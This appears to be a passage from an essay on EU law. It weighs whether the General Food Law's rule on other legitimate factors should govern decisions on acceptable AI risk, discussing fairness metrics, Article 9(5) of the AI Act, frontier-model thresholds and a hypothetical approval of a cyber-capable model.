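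More testing would help. If the model succeeded in 20 of 1,000 runs, the upper end would fall to about 3%, and the model would pass either way. Someone would still have to decide whether the extra runs are worth the cost and delay. More runs also wouldn't settle whether the 5% should apply to a single attempt or to all of a person's attempts together. With a 2% chance on each independent attempt, a person who can try ten times will succeed at least once about 18% of the time.

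### Rights, numbers and fairness

Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, find value judgments throughout AI regulation. They examine the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Rights such as dignity, privacy and equal treatment have several reasonable interpretations, so someone has to make value judgments about what they mean before anyone can measure the risk.

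Some of these choices concern which risks to select and how to define them. Orwat and colleagues, for example, criticise the Act for leaving out "chilling effects", in which people avoid lawful activities because they do not know how others will use their data. Other choices arise when assessors reduce a risk to a number. A metric for how hard it is to identify someone in a dataset measures anonymity but not the person's control over what others infer from the data and do with it. In food law's terms, all these judgments fall within the risk assessment.

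Officials also have to balance conflicting values, such as public security and privacy, and set acceptable levels of risk. These decisions are hard to separate from the assessment, though they seem to belong after it. Orwat and colleagues count sample size, the intensity of testing and which type of error to avoid among the normative choices. Doctors usually worry more about missing a disease, while criminal courts worry more about convicting an innocent person, so a single error standard would not suit both.

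Orwat and colleagues contrast AI with environmental and workplace safety, where knowledge of doses and their effects can help regulators set a limit. Science can explain how an algorithm comes to discriminate, but it cannot determine how much discrimination is acceptable. The difference is one of degree, since experts on bST had years of data and still disagreed about what to count.

Their clearest case is fairness metrics, which developers use to check how an algorithm treats different groups. Each metric reflects a particular idea of justice. Suppose, in another invented example, that 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and that 60 in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people. It would make no errors in either group, so it would satisfy a metric that compares error rates, but it would fail demographic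 parity, which requires equal approval rates. To approve 50 people from each group, the lender would have to refuse ten in the first group who would repay and lend to ten in the second who would not.

Someone who thinks justice means judging applicants by whether they will repay will prefer equal error rates, while someone who blames past injustice for differences in repayment between groups may prefer equal approval rates. A regulator that requires one of these metrics chooses between those views for everyone the rule affects. Both metrics compare groups, so neither shows whether the lender considered an applicant's own circumstances. Orwat and colleagues cite a Finnish tribunal that found statistics about other people an inadequate basis for judging one person's creditworthiness.

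They accept that numbers make it easier to compare designs and check compliance, but they object to treating the choice of number as merely technical. They want democratic bodies to make that choice, which the AI Act often does not ensure.

### Criteria for frontier models

Researchers have found the same choices in risk management for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares developers' practice with established technical standards. Under those standards, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before assessing risks, much as in a risk assessment policy. But the standards for AI mostly predate frontier models, and guidance on assessing impacts leaves open how to choose and apply dimensions such as privacy, fairness and well-being.

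Some older industries have set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers more often use capability thresholds, like the 5% limit in the example above, which are based on what a model can do rather than how likely anyone is to suffer harm. A developer that relies on them has already decided which harms to count, because capability tests reveal little about discrimination or other harms to rights. Ziosi and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Yeung on how hard it is to express such harms in risk-management terms.

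Developers also disagree about what to compare a model with. Some look only at the risk it adds relative to their previous model or a competitor's. If each release may be 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases can all pass while together multiplying the risk by about 2.6. Developers have no agreed way to combine different risks, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable.

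The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) addresses the choice in the 2-in-100 example. It calls for a safety margin to cover uncertainty, including the possibility that testers failed to bring out everything a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave such margins out. Without one, a developer whose model succeeded in 2 of 100 runs could report a pass and not mention the 7%.

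## Whether the food law rule would suit AI risk decisions

Nobody appears to have proposed giving AI regulators a rule copied from Article 6(3) of the General Food Law. Several scholars want public bodies to make the value judgments in AI regulation openly, but they don't use food law as the model. *EU AI Act and the Food System* addresses the reverse question of how AI law applies to farming and food. The case for a rule like Article 6(3) therefore has to be assembled from work in the two fields, and nobody has yet published criticism of it.

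The AI Act also has an Article 6(3), but it is a different rule. It exempts a system whose use is on the Act's high-risk list from the high-risk requirements if the system poses no significant risk of harm. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, makes that judgment.

### Who accepts risk under the AI Act

In food law, EFSA assesses a risk and the Commission or the legislature decides whether to accept it. Under the AI Act, the same body usually does both.

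| Decision | Who assesses the risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Which practices to ban (Article 5) | EU legislature | EU legislature |
| Which uses to add to the high-risk list (Article 7) | Commission | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Whether a listed system is exempt (Article 6(3)) | Provider | Provider, subject to later checks by authorities |
| Whether a high-risk system's residual risk is acceptable (Article 9(5)) | Provider | Provider, with an outside check for some products |
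| Whether to release a powerful general-purpose model | Developer | Developer, though the Commission can step in later |

Article 7 comes closest to the food law rule. Before the Commission adds a use to the list, Article 7(2), as adopted in 2024, requires it to consider how severe the harm could be, whether people can avoid relying on the system, and whether they can reverse its effects. It must also consider how large and likely the benefits are, which food lawyers would call another legitimate factor. But Article 7 only determines which systems must meet the high-risk requirements, not how much risk may remain once they do.

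Article 9(5) requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to be "judged to be acceptable" but gives no measure of acceptability. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no specific method for calculating risk in either the Commission's original impact assessment or its recent guidelines.

Technical standards may fill part of the gap. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing them at the Commission's request. A provider that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management.

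The delay was one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026. The amendments, in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They mainly changed deadlines and the powers of supervisory authorities, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Because of the postponement, no provider has yet had to defend a residual risk under Article 9(5), so there are no decided cases to compare with *Pfizer* or *Dextro Energy*.

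General-purpose models have separate rules, which already apply. Under the code of practice, developers of the most capable models set criteria for acceptable risk, test the model against them and report their reasons for going ahead. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers apply such criteria differently. Some treat reaching a threshold as a reason to stop a release, while others treat it as a signal to add safeguards and continue. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, to a dangerous model, but developers do not need the panel's opinion before releasing a model.

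### "As far as possible" or as far as is reasonable

The wording of Article 9(5) came out of a dispute about whether providers may consider cost. The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". While lawmakers were still negotiating, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that nobody could apply this test honestly.

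Their evidence came from medical devices, where EU law uses the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to a technical standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of reducing a risk further, and the standards body then clarified that European law did not allow economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices reported that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing a risk. Some consultants told their clients to keep analysing costs but to put the analysis in a separate document.

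Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, like the one in negligence law. Judges applying that test consider how likely and how severe a harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much less useful it would make the activity. A speed limit of 5 km/h, for example, would prevent many deaths but make driving far less useful.

Suppose a hospital's AI system wrongly ranks ten urgent patients in every 100,000 as non-urgent, and a €50 million redesign would reduce the ten to nine. Under a strict reading of "as far as possible", the provider must redesign it. Under a reasonableness test, the provider could consider whether the higher price would stop hospitals from buying a system that makes fewer mistakes than their staff do. The reasonableness test can also be the stricter of the two. Under it, a provider that had made every possible improvement still could not sell a system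 that did more harm than good.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that companies have an interest in resolving doubts in favour of lower costs. They therefore suggest a weighted version, "as low as reasonably practicable", which is used in workplace safety. It excuses a company from a precaution only when the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. They also want regulators and affected groups to help decide what is reasonable.

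The final text is a compromise. Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", which was the European Parliament's phrase. But the lawmakers dropped Parliament's requirement that risks be "reasonably" judged acceptable and its mention of outside stakeholders. Article 9(3) still includes a reasonableness standard, which limits the provider's duties to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

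Whether a provider may consider cost is therefore open. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the final text as a version of "as low as reasonably practicable", partly because recital 64 calls for proportionate measures. On this reading, the standard also tightens over time, because a bias that nobody can remove today stops being acceptable once someone finds out how to remove it. This is sensible policy, but the €50 million redesign is technically feasible, and a recital cannot override an article. Judging by its record on medical devices, the Commission might also take the article's wording literally.

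### Whether people want the system at all

Whether an AI application's residual risk is acceptable is a narrower question than whether the application itself is acceptable. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, working largely from the drafts, criticises the EU for abandoning an earlier and wider debate about whether AI applications fit the values of the communities that will live with them. A provider that follows the Act takes the application as given and reduces its risks. Mantelero would first ask whether the community accepts the application, and would involve independent experts and the people affected. He cites Sidewalk Toronto, a planned high-tech district, as a project that ran into trouble over such questions.

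Food law has more room for this concern. The EU banned bovine somatotropin largely because it harmed cows, and recital 19 lists societal and ethical factors. But the rule only requires officials to consider such factors. It does not give the public a role in the decision, which is half of what Mantelero wants.

Mantelero also doubts that standards bodies are fit to decide how providers should assess effects on fundamental rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino agree, noting that people from the technology industry dominate these bodies, which have little experience with human rights. Orwat and colleagues warn more generally that the normative choices in AI regulation may lack legitimacy when the Act leaves them to companies and standards bodies. A standards committee can specify how to measure a difference in error rates between men and women, but it has no mandate to decide how large a difference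 women should have to accept.

### The argument for a food-style rule

The case for borrowing from food law rests on four premises:

1. Evidence cannot determine how much AI risk is acceptable.
2. Whoever makes that decision therefore weighs other considerations, openly or not.
3. Publicly accountable bodies should do the weighing, and do it in the open.
4. Food law shows a workable way to arrange this.

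**Evidence and acceptable risk.** The claim about evidence is the most secure of the four. Toxicologists can often find a dose that does not harm laboratory animals and divide it by a safety factor, commonly 100, to get an acceptable daily intake for people. The factor reflects a judgment about how cautious to be, but it gives officials a number to start from. AI has no comparable dose, and Gasiola and colleagues show how much a risk estimate depends on what the assessor counts. If one interaction in a million causes harm, the risk of a single interaction looks negligible, but a system with a billion interactions a year will cause about a thousand harms. Severity is even harder to measure. An EU court awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred, but there is no established monetary value for damage to democracy.

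The lack of dose-response data for AI makes the scientific half of the food law model harder to copy, and people often cite it as a reason not to treat AI like food. But it also leaves more to judgment, which increases the need for a rule about who decides.

The history of medical devices suggests that people still weigh costs under a strict law but may hide it, since manufacturers who were told to ignore costs had a reason to conceal their calculations. An outright ban also involves weighing, which the legislature does in advance. The AI Act prohibits systems that infer employees' emotions at work, but allows them for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues take such exceptions as evidence that the whole Act balances harm to rights against a system's purpose, and then the benefit of regulating against the burden.

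**Who should decide.** Developers gain from a favourable answer, which is the main reason for moving the decision away from them. Gasiola and colleagues call the danger "risk hacking". A provider that has recorded 100 interactions without harm could report a zero probability of harm, although a true rate of 3% would produce the same record about one time in twenty. Collecting less data would then make a system look safer. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in US aviation the regulator, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

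Developers can fairly reply that they understand their models better than any official does, and that no government could judge every recruitment tool and credit-scoring system. But food law does not require officials to inspect every apple. A public body sets a residue limit, and the grower decides how to farm within that limit and is responsible for selling safe food. Under Article 9(5), the AI provider in effect also sets the limit.

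A more troubling objection is that public bodies may be no more cautious than companies. Mantelero explains the Act's mild treatment of risk partly by Europe's wish to build up a weak AI industry. A rule that invited officials to consider economic factors could give that wish more weight. Critics of the food law rule have a similar fear, that it benefits powerful interests. Openness is only a partial remedy because it does not stop officials from accepting a risk to help an industry. It does let opponents see that they have done so, just as Dextro Energy could see why it had lost.

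The food law rule would also need changing to handle fundamental rights. In food law, the risk is harm to health, and ethical or economic concerns are additional. For much of AI, a violation of rights is itself the risk. If officials treated discrimination as one more factor alongside cost and feasibility, they could allow it when preventing it would be expensive enough.

Not all rights are absolute. European courts regularly decide whether a limit on privacy or free expression is proportionate to a legitimate aim, so some balancing is unavoidable. Gasiola and colleagues suggest considering severity first and probability second. On their account, harm to the core of a right always outweighs the system's purpose, although a low probability of harm can still put the system in a lower risk class. An AI version of Article 6(3) would have to include harm to rights in the risk assessment and prevent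 other legitimate factors, such as cost, from justifying harm to the core of a right. The lower cost of a system for screening job applicants could then help justify some extra paperwork for them, but not unlawful discrimination.

The weakest premise is that food law's arrangement would work for AI, because it depends on institutions that AI regulation lacks. EFSA has its own staff and legal identity and must publish its opinions, and the EU has no equivalent body for AI. The scientific panel on AI is independent but advisory, and the AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Office's assessments would come from the institution making the decision. Supporters of a food-style rule can answer that the EU created EFSA only after food scandals. The AI panel could grow into something similar, but until then the Commission would often have only the developer's assessment to consider.

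*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament urge the EU to build this capacity. They complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and want officials to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

Food law also requires a company to get permission before it sells a new pesticide or prints a new health claim, which gives the Commission a decision in which to weigh other factors and publish its reasons. AI developers need no such permission to release a general-purpose model. A similar rule for AI could still govern the decisions the Commission does make, such as changing the high-risk list, issuing guidance on acceptable risk or restricting a model after release. It could govern releases only if the EU also required prior approval,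 which would be a much larger change than adding a sentence about legitimate factors.

### Mythos under a food-style rule

Mythos, a model Anthropic introduced in 2026, illustrates what that change would involve. The open letter describes it as the leader among new models with dangerous cyberattack capabilities. At present, a developer like Anthropic tests its own model, applies its own thresholds and decides whether to release it. The Commission tends to ask questions later. In November 2026, Uuk reports, it was asking Anthropic and OpenAI how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response.

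Under a food-style rule with a power of prior approval, the Commission would first publish a risk assessment policy specifying which kinds of computer network the model should attack in tests, how many attempts it should get, and whether to use the best estimate of its success rate or the upper end. An independent body would then run the tests and estimate the likely harm if everyone could use the model, if only vetted security teams could, and if nobody outside the company could. Its role would end once it had reported those estimates and their uncertainties.

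The Commission would weigh those estimates together with other factors. A model that finds security flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, so the benefit depends heavily on who gets it first. Feasibility would matter too, because restricting access is pointless if the company cannot keep others out. The Commission might also consider what a delay would cost European firms. It could allow access for security teams alone, as a provisional measure with a review date, and publish the factors behind its decision. If it rejected the assessors' findings, the standard in *Pfizer* would require it to give reasons of the same scientific level as theirs. If it accepted their findings but allowed a wider release to help defenders, it would have to name that benefit so that others could challenge it.

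Delay would be a serious problem. Dextro Energy waited more than three years for a decision on its health claims, and in that time AI developers would now release several generations of models. An approval system for AI would need to work in weeks, probably with assessors testing models during training. Approval before release would also come too late for some risks, since developers often use their most advanced systems internally first. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how companies make decisions about this internal use.

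Refusing an AI model would protect Europeans less than refusing a food product does. When the EU bans a pesticide residue or a growth hormone, border inspectors can keep the product off the market, and consumers avoid most of the exposure. If the EU refused a model like Mythos and another country allowed its general release, attackers there could still use it against European hospitals, while the hospitals' own security teams would not have it.
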